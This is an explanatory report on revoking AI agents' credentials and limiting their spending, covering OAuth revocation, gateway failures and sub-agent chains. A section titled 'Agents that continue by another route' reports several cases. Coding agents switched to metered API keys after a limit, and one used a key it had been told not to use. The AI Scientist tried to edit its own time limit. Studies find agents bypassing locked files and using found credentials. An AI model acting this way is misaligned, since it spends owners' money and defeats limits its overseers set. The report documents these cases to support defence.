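Many agents use OAuth instead, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. The program gets an access token, which it presents with each request, and often a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define how to cancel them:

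1. The program sends the token to the server that issued it and identifies itself.
2. The server checks that the token belongs to that program.
3. The server invalidates the token. If it is a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it can.
4. The server returns code 200. If it returns 503 instead, the program must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

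The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so an access token may keep working until it expires. The server returns code 200 both when it revokes a token and when it doesn't recognise the token, so a host that sends the wrong token by mistake gets a success code while the real token still works.

This request has to come from the program that holds the token, which is awkward when the owner wants to stop that program. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a request that a separate security tool can send. The request cancels all of a user's tokens and makes the user sign in again before getting new ones. This would stop an agent that works through the user's account, but also every other program that relies on those tokens.

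How quickly a revoked access token stops working depends on how services check it. A service can check a self-contained token without contacting the issuer, so it may keep accepting the token until it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised a way for services to check with the issuer whether a token is still active. Revocation then takes effect at the next check, but each check adds a network exchange. If a service saves time by reusing each result for a minute, a revoked token can keep working for up to a minute.

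One compromise is to give the agent short-lived tokens, which it has to renew every few minutes. The owner can then withdraw access by having the issuer refuse the next renewal. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives five minutes as an example and notes that renewals slow the work down a little.

An issuer can also notify other services when it withdraws access. OpenID Foundation (2025) announced final standards for such messages, including the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). Its "session revoked" message can include who or what ended the session and why. In an example from the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025), an automatic policy ended a session because the user's device no longer met the rules.

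A host can give an agent access through revocable capabilities. In Zhang's Agent libOS, a capability is a record of which resource an agent may use and how, with an optional expiry time and limit on the number of uses. The host checks it before each operation. Revocations still apply when the host restores an agent from a saved copy, so the agent doesn't regain rights it lost after the copy was made.

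The last method is never to give the agent a key. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a custodian that holds the credentials, checks that the agent has permission, and makes the call itself. The agent then has no credential to copy or leak, and the owner can withdraw its access in one place, as long as the agent has no other credential. The custodian in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), which creates a new credential for every action, added 28 milliseconds to each action in a test on Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and 137 milliseconds on AWS. Either delay is hardly noticeable next to a model call that takes several seconds.

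### How much the agent can still spend

Suppose an agent starts spending r dollars a minute that its owner doesn't want. The owner or the software takes d minutes to detect this and revoke the credential, which then works for another v minutes. Calls under way at that moment finish later and add u dollars. The total exposure is:

**exposure = r × (d + v) + u**

If an agent spends $5 a minute and the problem takes ten minutes to detect, a credential that stays valid for another hour brings total spending to 5 × (10 + 60) = $350, not counting calls already under way. If the credential stays valid for only another five minutes, the total is $75. These are worst cases. If tokens are on average halfway through their lives when the owner acts, the totals are $200 for hour-long tokens and $62.50 for five-minute ones.

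Once tokens last only five minutes, faster detection saves more than shortening them further. Cutting their lifetime to one minute saves at most $20 and raises renewals from 12 to 60 an hour. Detecting the problem in five minutes instead of ten saves $25.

The table applies the same rate to delays that researchers measured in 2025 and 2026, leaving out detection except where noted.

| Credential or system | Time until it stopped working | Spending at $5 a minute |
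|---|---|---|
| Google API key | 16 minutes at the median, 23 at most | $80 to $115 |
| Newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | $5 |
| Google service-account key | About 5 seconds | $0.42 |
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds | $0.33 |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | 2.6 seconds on average, 5.2 at most | $0.22 to $0.43 |
| Ghifiardi's gateway | At most 0.3 seconds, including detection | Under $0.03 |

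The broker's average is about what one would expect from checking for revocations every five seconds, since a revocation arrives halfway through that interval on average. Ghifiardi's figure comes from a single observation in a small laboratory set-up. It measures the time from the start of a suspicious login to the first refused request, so it includes detection, but in a case that was very easy to detect. The Google and AWS figures come from tests of the keys without an agent. Four seconds can still be too long. Leon cites earlier research in which a deleted AWS key remained valid long enough to create new credentials.

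For most owners, detection is probably the longest delay. TechRadar's *USD15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* describes an attacker who used a developer's publicly accessible Google key to flood Gemini with requests. The developer revoked the key within minutes of receiving a billing alert, so a faster way to delete it would have saved very little. The charges had already reached $15,400 by the time the alert arrived because Google's billing data were late.

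An owner can also limit the number of times an agent may use a credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this because expiry times work poorly for fast agents. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour could have spent over $4,000 more with a token valid for another five minutes, but only about $167 more with 50 uses left, at about $3.33 a call. The limit helps only if a person or program decides whether to renew the credential. If the agent gets another 50 uses automatically, it can keep spending until someone detects the problem.

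### Work that continues without a key

A service usually checks the credential when it accepts a request, not while it does the work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what an owner can and can't conclude from the usual signs that an agent has stopped. The table gives three of these signs.

| What the owner observes | What it establishes | What may still be active |
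|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted or attempted it | The work itself and any jobs it started |
| The agent's program has ended | That one program has stopped | Remote jobs, queued messages and scheduled tasks |
| The issuer has revoked a token | That token no longer works | Other tokens made from it, and work already accepted |

They tested this with a scheduled action and no real provider. The action still took effect in two runs where they only cancelled the task, and in one where they only stopped issuing new permissions. It failed in both runs where the service also refused to complete work under the old permission. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found a related problem in several agent frameworks, where a tool's action could take effect after the host had reported the run as cancelled.

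Ordinary model calls still under way when access is withdrawn add little to the possible cost. Ten calls at $0.18 each add $1.80. A long research job on the provider's servers can add far more. Revoking the AWS key of the agent that rented five servers would have left the servers running, at about $272 an hour, until the owner shut them down.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, under common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but a deal may still bind the agent's owner if the supplier acted in good faith and hadn't heard of the revocation. An owner who revokes a purchasing agent's access should therefore tell the agent's suppliers.

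### Reports of charges after deletion

Several Gemini customers have reported charges that continued after they disabled their keys. In *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a customer gave a research agent a document of about 65,000 tokens, with a spending cap eventually set at €8. The runs failed without showing any charge, and the customer turned off the key. Four days later, the customer owed €138 for more than 26 million input tokens.

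Turning off the key didn't prevent the bill, but the bill alone doesn't prove the customer's assumption that the agent kept rereading the document on Google's servers for 92 hours. Reading the document 400 times would use 26 million tokens, but so would a single run of 90 model calls in which each step added 5,000 tokens to the history. The agent could have finished such a run in an hour or two, before the customer turned off the key, and the charge could have appeared days later.

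In *[CRITICAL-BUG] Massive Overbilling by Gemini API (Over $70k)*, a company reported much larger charges, more than $70,000 for usage it says it never incurred. The total reportedly rose by nearly $10,000 a day after the company had deleted every key. Slow deletion can't explain this, because 23 minutes of extra access at that rate costs about $160. Another user in the thread pointed out that charges take one or two days to appear, which could account for up to $20,000, and someone else suspected stolen keys. The best explanation is probably a billing error, since Google had acknowledged false charges for image generation and promised refunds. Google confirmed another billing error in *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), and its spending caps hadn't prevented that one either.

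Other reports are harder to interpret. PPC Land describes a developer who deleted all keys and saw the debt grow by $200 within 20 minutes. That fits the delay in Leon's tests, but late billing or the image-generation error could also explain it. In *Gemini API cost suddenly skyrocketed*, a user concluded from the logs that a 30-second call had looped for 37 hours and 41 minutes, but nobody else in the thread confirmed it. Customers in *Sudden increase in charges of Gemini API* reported charges for storing cached text, €500 a day in one case, when they had no cached text left. A real storage charge would continue after the owner deleted the key, because it depends on time, not requests.

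Together, these reports are weak evidence that jobs keep running without a key and good evidence that an owner can't tell from a bill whether revocation worked. The provider's log of requests for each key is a better guide, although it may leave out a job that started before the key was revoked. An owner who wants to be sure can also cancel running jobs and turn off the whole service for the project. One customer in *How to limit my budget cost say $30 a month* recommends having a budget alert turn the service off automatically.

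### Confirming that every gateway has stopped

An organisation with several gateways has to get each revocation to all of them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when part of this fails. They used eight gateways and two relay servers, each meant to pass revocations to four of the gateways. One relay received the revocation, stored it and returned a success code, but the researchers had blocked its connection to its gateways. Of the 225 calls in total, 112 went to those four gateways, which let them all through, and each one changed a file or database.

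The result was the same in all 60 repetitions because the layout determined it. The experiment shows how a revocation can fail while appearing to succeed, but not how often this happens. The researchers then ran the experiment with a live agent working on file and database tasks. When the revocation reached the gateway, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateway refused them all. When the revocation didn't reach the gateway, the agent made 344 calls across another 20 runs, and 145 of those calls changed something.

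A success code from the issuer or a relay does not show that every gateway has stopped accepting a revoked credential. The owner needs confirmation from each gateway, or can try a harmless call through each one with that credential. Neither method works for a gateway that has lost its connection, because no message can reach it. Only an expiry time limits the damage in that case. If tokens last five minutes, a disconnected gateway that checks expiry will refuse the old one within five minutes.

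### Sub-agents with their own credentials

If a parent agent gives its sub-agents copies of its key, deleting that key stops all of them, along with any unrelated program that uses it. If the sub-agents have separate tokens made from the parent's, revoking the parent's token may leave theirs working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone shuts down their supervisor. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* called revocation along such chains "largely unsolved" in October 2025.

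Newer designs tie the sub-agent's access to its parent's. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a sub-agent's credential can't last longer than its parent's, and revoking the parent's credential invalidates every credential below it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* describes a service that checks every token in the chain, which takes longer the deeper the chain is. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, a sub-agent four levels down waits 200 milliseconds per call. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites a method that avoids these checks by requiring regular proof that the parent is still active. With a proof every minute, a sub-agent could remain active for about a minute after its parent stops.

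Cutting off everything below a parent can also stop work that should continue. Suppose the sales and billing agents share a translation agent, and the owner revokes the sales agent's access. The translation agent should finish its work for billing and drop its work for sales. To allow this, *VERA* (2026) revokes one link between agents instead of the whole sub-agent. Zhu and Wang add that the sub-agent must explicitly switch to the remaining permission before it continues. Otherwise it could keep doing the sales agent's work under billing's permission.

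### Snowflake's procedure and who may reinstate

The data company Snowflake lets customers connect revocation to a monthly budget. In Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, the procedure goes like this:

1. When spending on an agent reaches 100% of its budget, a script removes a group of users' access to it.
2. An administrator can reinstate some of them, for example during a busy earnings season.
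3. At 200%, the script runs again and removes their access too.
4. At the start of the next month, another script restores access.

The second threshold is a good idea because an exception for a few people would otherwise have no upper limit. But enforcement can take up to eight hours, or two with a faster option. An agent that uses 500 credits an hour on a 10,000-credit budget could reach 14,000 credits before the first revocation. To stay within 10,000, the owner would have to trigger the script at 60% of the budget, or at 90% with the faster option. The script also doesn't remove access that users have through another role, and the budget can miss usage that starts in a different Snowflake product.

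The monthly restoration works well for spending but not for security, because the script restores access without checking why users lost it. If an administrator had removed the same access mid-month because of suspicious behaviour, the script would restore it on the first day of the next month. For security problems, an owner should therefore use a separate block that no scheduled script can lift.

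Who should reinstate an agent depends on why it lost access. Someone responsible for the budget can approve more money, but a leaked key needs someone who can find out how it leaked and issue a new one. *OpenAgenet* leaves new credentials to each organisation's policy. Whatever the policy, the agent shouldn't be able to reinstate itself, and restoring a leaked key should be difficult. Google lets customers restore deleted keys, which helps if a key was deleted by mistake but would also let a thief use a stolen key again.

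### When the checking service fails

If a gateway can't reach the service that holds budgets and revocations, it can block calls or permit them. The choice depends on how much harm would come from wrongly blocking a call or wrongly permitting one, and Liu and colleagues don't recommend either option as a universal rule.

Suppose the service is down for an hour, the agents' work is worth $200 an hour, and a runaway agent would spend $300 in that time. If an agent runs away in one hour out of a hundred, permitting calls costs $3 on average and blocking them costs $200, so permitting them is clearly better for ordinary spending checks. But if the owner has just revoked a key because a thief is using it, misuse is almost certain, and permitting calls with that key could cost the full $300. The calculation also changes if an attacker can cause the outage, because it will then happen when the attacker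 wants to spend.

A gateway can avoid some of this by continuing to block the credentials on its latest revocation list. It can also permit calls for a limited time or amount. In all 1,000 simulated failures, the *Sovereign Execution Broker* relied on its last revocation data until they expired, then refused everything. An owner could instead let each gateway spend $20 while it is cut off. With eight gateways, a failure would then cost at most $160, provided each counts its own calls correctly.

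### Attackers who trigger revocation

Lodderstedt and colleagues argue that an attacker who guesses a program's token could do much more damage by using it than by revoking it. This is true of thieves, but a competitor who wants to take a shop's AI assistant offline might be satisfied with revoking its token. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that attackers could flood the revocation server with requests. A thief could do this to keep the owner from cancelling a stolen token, which is another reason to let tokens expire on their own.

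Automatic triggers are easier to abuse because the attacker doesn't need the token, only a way to make the agent look suspicious. An attacker who controls a tool could return answers that push the agent's spending above its normal range. In Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent lost its access without an attacker's involvement. The gateway had planted a fake key where an intruder might look and revoked the access of anyone who used it. The agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one and used that instead. An attacker could probably cause this deliberately by directing an agent to the fake key.

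The gateway rejected forged revocation orders and copies of earlier genuine ones. This protection is essential, but it doesn't help when a genuine alert is raised about an agent that has done nothing wrong. In that case, a short block limits the harm. If an agent is revoked at 6 p.m. and stays blocked until someone reviews the case at 9 a.m. the next day, one false alarm takes it offline for 15 hours. If the block lasts only 15 minutes, an attacker has to keep triggering the alarm to keep the agent offline.

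A thief can resume spending when a temporary block ends. If each detection takes ten minutes and each block lasts 15, a thief who spends $5 a minute gets $50 in every 25-minute cycle, or $120 an hour instead of $300. A sensible rule is to make the first automatic block short and let a second one on the same day last until a person has reviewed it. An attacker could still trigger two blocks on purpose to keep the agent offline, so an agent that the business depends on needs someone available at night to reinstate it.

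## Agents that continue by another route

If an owner blocks one key but the agent can read another, the agent can keep working at the owner's expense. Circumvention means that an agent continues its task by a route that its ceiling does not cover and its owner has not approved, whatever the agent's reasons. An agent that assumes a second key is a spare and an agent that ignores a rule against using it have both circumvented the ceiling, at the same cost to the owner.

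### What counts as circumvention

A limit can cover the route an agent takes and still fail because of a malfunction. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case that the agent did nothing to cause. The host reported that a command with a three-second timeout had timed out, but the command kept running until it finished, holding up the agent for 45 seconds.

In an outside attack, someone else spends the credits. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used up $600,000 of credits.

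Agents also exceed budgets because they count badly. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) found that some agents couldn't manage a token budget even when told what it was. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), where agents fill a shopping basket, only 85% of the baskets with a maximum price stayed within it. The rest went over by mistake, not because the agent had found another way to pay.

A workaround is permitted if the owner has approved it. For example, if the owner tells a gateway to switch to a cheaper model when an agent reaches its limit, an agent that continues with the cheaper model is doing what the owner wanted.

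The table sorts circumvention by what the ceiling leaves out. One incident can belong to several classes.

| What the ceiling leaves out | How the work continues |
|---|---|
| Another credential | The agent uses a key with its own budget, or with none |
| Another billing account | The work moves to a service that sends a separate bill |
| A child process | A program that the agent started makes the paid calls, outside the host's count |
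| An unpriced resource | The agent uses something the ceiling doesn't count, such as rented servers under a token limit |
| A balance that refills itself | The account buys more credit whenever it runs out |
| A figure the agent can write | The ceiling depends on a number that the agent supplies or can edit |

The last class includes budget labels that the caller makes up, progress reports that the agent writes about itself, and limits set in code that the agent can edit. An early case of the third kind, from 2024, involved the AI Scientist, a program built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit that the agent can edit is a poor one with any model, but the models of that time were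 much weaker than today's, so the case is weak evidence of how often current agents would do this.

Automatic top-ups can remove a spending ceiling even when the agent does nothing wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, describes Branden Jenkins, the head of a software company, whose account automatically bought another $1,000 of credit each time it ran out. Jenkins was directing the work from his phone, so the agent wasn't circumventing a limit. An agent working alone on that account would have had no ceiling except the limit on Jenkins's card.

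### The Codex session

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes dividing a large image and video job among ten Codex sessions in July 2026. All ten ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has a usage limit. The developer told each session to keep working until it had completed its batch, and added a list of prohibitions. The list ruled out the ChatGPT website but didn't mention OpenAI's API, which charges by the token, because the developer had no plan to use it.

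According to the post, one session reached the subscription limit, and the agent then wrote Python scripts that called the metered API. The scripts took their key from a configuration file belonging to the developer's application. The developer first said this file was in the agent's working folder, but later corrected this, saying it was at the top of the project, a few levels above. The scripts could also call Google's Gemini with a key from the same file, and Google charged for those calls too.

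The developer reports that OpenAI's usage export shows 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, at a cost of about $453. The account automatically recharged three times during the incident, for a total of $329.25. Codex's log showed none of the metered calls because the scripts ran as separate programs. The developer found the spending on the billing page.

The month's total was $812.47, although the developer had set a $600 limit with alerts at 80% and 100%. The post doesn't establish why. If OpenAI's separate hard limit was switched off, the $600 setting only triggered the alerts. The rest of the month's usage came to about $359, so at least $241 of the $600 was still available when the incident began. A hard limit could therefore have prevented at most $212 of the incident's $453.

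The order of events is less certain than the post's title implies. The developer cites lines 1 to 17 of the saved transcript for the first draft of a script, and the last few lines, from 4,434 on, for the limit message. If the transcript is in order, the agent started on the scripts before that message appeared. The developer says in a reply that the scripts came afterwards, and an earlier limit message may be missing from the transcript. But if the scripts came first, the agent chose the metered API as an ordinary way of doing the job, before anything had blocked it. The owner would still have an overrun, and the subscription limit still wouldn't have covered the API, but it would be wrong to say that the agent had refused to stop.

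This account comes only from the developer, though it quotes transcripts and billing records in unusual detail. In its first support reply, as quoted by the developer, OpenAI said that scripts like these count as API usage. OpenAI staff later wrote on the forum that they were reviewing the case, and closed the thread without publishing any findings.

### The forbidden key at Improvado

Improvado, a company that sells marketing-data software, describes a similar incident on its blog. Its agents were running τ-bench, a test based on customer-service tasks, under a subscription the company had already paid for. One line in the system prompt, the standing instructions the host sends with every call, told the agent not to use a certain API key. One night, when an agent couldn't complete a run by the intended route, it rewrote the test's simulation software to call the same models with the forbidden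 key, which it found in a local configuration file. It had spent $1,768 by morning.

Charges on the key came to $4,167 over five benchmark runs, 94% of its total for that month. Improvado doesn't say how much of the other $2,399 came from agents breaking the rule. The key had no cap and no alerts, and 161 scripts shared it. After Improvado removed the key from the configuration file, daily spending fell from about $278 to under $2.

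Improvado gives no transcript and doesn't identify the obstacle, which may not have been a usage limit. The agent that rewrote the software also may not have had the rule in its instructions. It could have been a sub-agent, for example, and the rule might have been given only to its parent. Improvado also has a commercial interest in the story, since the article advertises agents with "enforced spend limits". Still, Improvado probably didn't invent the story, because it embarrasses the company.

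The incidents differ mainly in whether the agent had been told not to use the metered API. The Codex developer had given no such instruction, but now includes one in every task and believes it would have prevented the incident. Improvado had given one, and by its account the agent used the key anyway.

### How often agents obey a written limit

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had another model simulate both the user and the computer for the rest. They tested three models in three situations, for 900 runs in all. In one situation, the agent's own credential failed and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs, depending on the model. The true risk is probably higher, because in some runs the agent never came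 across the credential.

In another situation, the agent had to change a locked file. Without a written rule, agents tried to get past the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing or unlocking locked files. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to get past the lock. Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 runs, and in one of these it called the rule a "hard constraint" before looking for a way around it.

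So a written rule can change behaviour a great deal, and Improvado goes too far when it dismisses prompt instructions as a way to control spending. But zero bypasses in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If 20 agents meet an obstacle every night and each has a 3% chance of ignoring the rule, the chance that at least one ignores it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46% per night. The rule also doesn't limit what that agent spends.

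In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models restricted access to databases and left an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but they had seen it in only 106, so the rate among agents that knew about it was 23%. Most used it after the database had refused a request. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, accounted for 20 of the 24 cases. Kaya and colleagues made this count after seeing the data, and larger models may behave differently. In 288 trials of the task designed to test for this behaviour, no agent found the credential, though agents in 127 of them tried unsuccessfully to guess an administrator's identity.

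The software around the model can matter as much as the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks that offered opportunities to do more than the user wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Asking didn't noticeably reduce the work done. Across models, agents completed 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

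Qu and colleagues also removed the part of the prompt that set out what the agent was allowed to do. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, this raised one model's rate of unauthorised actions from 0% to 17.1%. In a larger, more varied set, the increase was only 2.6 percentage points, so the benefit of spelling out the limits depends heavily on the task.

Only a few experiments involve money. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets for buying data, with real payments to simulated sellers. The agents passed 304 of 324 tasks about buying data within a budget. That is not quite the rate at which they stayed within it, since a run could also fail because of a wrong answer. Three of the models made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks. Others were easy to overcharge, and when a seller asked for a second payment for the same data, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases.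 (The researchers' company runs the gateway that the test used.)

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested agents on refund requests above a $500 limit. Some agents had only hints in the tool descriptions, which a model could ignore. For others, a simulated version of the researchers' own product checked each call, and no refund above $500 went through. A hint is weaker than a clear rule, so the comparison doesn't show how well a written limit would have worked. But no wording can guarantee that a model will comply, while the check blocks the refund even when the model makes the wrong choice.

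None of these experiments tested an agent that had reached its spending ceiling and had access to another paid key. The two incidents show that agents can switch to another key, but nobody has measured how often they do.

### Who is responsible

OpenAI's own findings give some support to people who blame the model. The Codex session ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten days before the charges, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that this model went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, although the absolute rate was low. It attributed misbehaviour in coding partly to "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". In one example, a user had asked the model to keep a job running. When the job couldn't read its files, the model found stored access tokens and copied them to another machine without permission. OpenAI added that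 prompts emphasising persistence can make such behaviour more pronounced. In the Codex session, the developer had told the agent to keep working until it was done.

Others blame the set-up. One participant in the forum thread wrote that "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost", and another called the incident a user error. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, draws the same distinction between whether an agent has the technical means to buy something and whether its user would want it to. Software usually checks only whether the agent has the means. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) found two related faults in other incidents: any program the agent starts can read its keys, and services can't distinguish an agent's request from its owner's. A provider that receives a valid key therefore has no reason to refuse the call.

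If Improvado's account is accurate, its case is mainly a failure of the model, because the owner had withheld permission in writing. The exposed key let the agent spend the money, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored the instruction. Lim and Neo's results make it hard to blame the owner alone, since three models given the same written rule behaved differently.

The Codex case is closer to a set-up failure. No rule covered the metered API, and coding agents are useful largely because they try another method when one fails. A participant in the thread mentioned Codex switching between several ways of connecting to GitHub, which costs nothing and is usually welcome. But the developer hadn't authorised any spending. The limit message listed two options, buying credit or waiting until 25 July, and a cautious model would have let the developer choose.

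Each bill arose because an agent could reach a key and used it without asking. Owners can't retrain the model, but they can move the key out of its reach, so it makes sense for them to do that first. This doesn't excuse the model's behaviour, which the companies that sell agents are in a much better position to change.

The developer reports that OpenAI closed the first support case without compensation, citing its terms of use, and that Google gave the same answer. A forum participant suggested that Codex should request approval before moving from a subscription to metered charges, ideally for a fixed amount. The developer replied that Codex already prompts the user at the limit, but that the scripts bypassed the prompt by calling the API directly. A better approval screen would therefore not have prevented these charges.

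### Closing each gap

If an agent can use several routes, its real ceiling is the total of what it can spend on all of them:

**most an agent can spend = sum of the budgets on every route it can reach**

If an agent can use even one route that has no cap, its total spending has no cap. Separate caps help only if the keys are also stored in separate places. Suppose Improvado had replaced its shared key with 161 keys, one per script, each capped at $20. An agent that could read one key could spend up to $20, but an agent that could read a file containing all of them could spend up to $3,220.

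**Another credential.** The surest fix is to keep keys where the agent can't read them and have a broker make the paid calls. The main drawback is having to change everything that now reads the key directly. At 15 minutes a script, 161 scripts would take about 40 hours. Improvado calls its fix cheap but doesn't mention what happened to the other scripts. Other organizations could face a lot of work too, since an analysis cited in *Agent Authenticator* found that 53% of 5,205 open-source tool servers relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. An owner short of time can start by removing keys from the projects where agents work unattended.

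**Another billing account.** Every provider whose key the agent can reach needs its own hard cap, preferably on an account or project that only agents use. In the Codex case, the Gemini key also served the developer's live application, so a cap low enough to limit the agent's spending could have taken the application offline. The developer also couldn't work out how much of the bill came from the agent. Separate projects solve both problems, but someone has to maintain a limit on each.

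**A child process.** Khan's guarantee for reservations covers only calls made inside the program that does the counting, so a host that used reservations would have missed the scripts. The owner can instead run the agent on an isolated machine that can reach the internet only through a gateway. Ordinary scripts that download software or data will then fail until someone approves the addresses they need, which is a nuisance when the work varies. A simpler but partial measure is an alert on each key's hourly spending at the provider, though someone has to read it in time.

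If an agent continues by using a resource that its spending ceiling doesn't count, the owner can add the resource to the count or take away access to it. For servers, the owner could replace the agent's login to the whole cloud account with a tool that reserves the full price before renting a server for a fixed number of hours. Someone has to build the tool and keep its prices current, and the agent can rent only what the tool offers.

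When an account refills automatically, its spending ceiling is the current balance plus the total of all the refills allowed. Jenkins's account, limited to one refill a month, could have spent at most its balance plus $1,000. The drawback is that work stops when the money runs out, even if that happens overnight.

The host should keep the limit, the count and the evidence of progress outside any file that the agent can edit. An agent with a good reason to run longer, such as a nearly finished experiment, then has to ask a person or a program for more time.

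A written rule is still worth adding because it takes only one sentence. The Codex developer's new version forbids metered APIs and other paid calls, and requires the agent to save its state and stop when it reaches a limit. The second instruction is useful because it gives a blocked agent something it is allowed to do. A ban on all paid calls is too broad for an agent that needs to buy things, so its owner should name the services it may pay for and the amount it may spend on each.

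## What ceilings do to legitimate work

A false stop delays the owner's work, and if the host hasn't saved that work, the owner also loses everything the run has spent. Suppose a task needs $5 and a $4 ceiling stops it. Starting again under a higher ceiling brings the total to $9. Software that restarts the task under the same ceiling spends $4 on every attempt and never finishes. Only a ceiling on total spending across all attempts would end that loop.

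A stopped run can also leave changes half finished. A coding agent stopped after renaming a function in 12 of 20 files leaves a program that doesn't work, which is worse than if it had never started. If the task restarts from the beginning, the agent may send the same email or place the same order twice.

The rule that interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows in Zhang and colleagues' test was an extreme case, but ordinary ceilings can also cut off a lot of work. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) limited the number of tool calls an agent could make for each question it answered about large collections of linked data. A limit of 10 calls cut off 62 of 148 questions in one set and 118 of 258 in another. A limit of 30 cut off 3 and 11 respectively, and higher limits brought no further gain. Once the limit was high enough, the average question took 11 to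 13 turns, so the agent needed a ceiling of more than twice its average use.

Removing a ceiling doesn't always make the work succeed. In *Agent in a Bottle*, agents had to build a cheap program that could do a task in place of the model. When the researchers stopped enforcing the budget, Claude Opus 5's average score on one task rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most agents still fell short of what their models could do directly, so the budget wasn't their main problem.

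### A payment that stops halfway

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. For each invoice, it does the following:

1. It checks the invoice against the order.
2. It sends the payment.
3. It marks the invoice as paid in the accounts.
4. It emails the supplier.

A ceiling can stop an agent after it pays a $400 invoice but before it records the payment. The accounts still list the invoice as unpaid, so the next run pays it again. The ceiling saves the few cents that the model call to record the payment would have cost, but the company is short $400 until the supplier returns the duplicate payment.

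A checkpoint would help. This is a record of the task's progress that the host saves outside the model's history. With a checkpoint after every step, the next run can start at step 3. However, the run could stop after the payment goes out but before the host saves the checkpoint, so the host should also save a note before the payment, such as "about to pay invoice 1043". If a restarted run finds that note with no recorded result, the host checks with the payment service whether the payment went through before doing anything else.

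An operation is repeat-safe, or idempotent, if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is repeat-safe, but subtracting $400 from a balance is not. A fixed identifier, like the one in Zhu and Wang's design, makes a payment repeat-safe. The identifier should come from the invoice, because the payment service can't recognise a repeat if each run generates a new identifier. If the service deletes identifiers after a day, a task that stops on Friday and restarts on Monday could still pay the invoice twice.

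It is better not to stop between those steps at all. Before starting a step that needs a follow-up, the host can check that enough money remains for both:

**remaining budget ≥ most the step could cost + most it could cost to finish cleanly**

Suppose the model calls for step 2, the payment, and step 3, the bookkeeping, could cost six cents each, and a closing note for whoever takes over could cost four. The host then starts the payment only if at least 16 cents remain. With ten cents left, it stops before paying, and the accounts correctly show the invoice as unpaid. If the host reserved money for only one call at a time, it would have allowed the payment and might then have refused the bookkeeping. Reserving the full 16 cents leaves some money unused, which is a significant drawback under a $1 ceiling but hardly matters under a $20 one.

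Some agents hand in whatever they have when the budget runs out. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding agent SWE-agent submits its existing edits once it exceeds a dollar limit. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, instructs agents to submit partial work for partial credit. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent that, if it still has no answer when it runs out of tool calls or nearly runs out of tokens, must answer from its most promising line of enquiry.

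This makes sense in an exam, where a partial answer may earn partial credit. In ordinary work, an answer based on half the evidence can do harm if the owner thinks it is finished. The host should mark such work as incomplete and keep edits in a separate copy until the task is done.

### Telling an agent its budget

An agent that can see its remaining budget could, in principle, plan around it and avoid a false stop. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) tested this with a small addition to the host called Budget Tracker. After each tool result, it adds a few lines showing how many calls the agent has used and has left for each tool. The initial instructions also tell the agent to try three to five varied searches at once while at least 70% of the budget remains. Below 30%, it should make one focused search, and below 10% it should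 avoid the depleted tool unless a call is essential.

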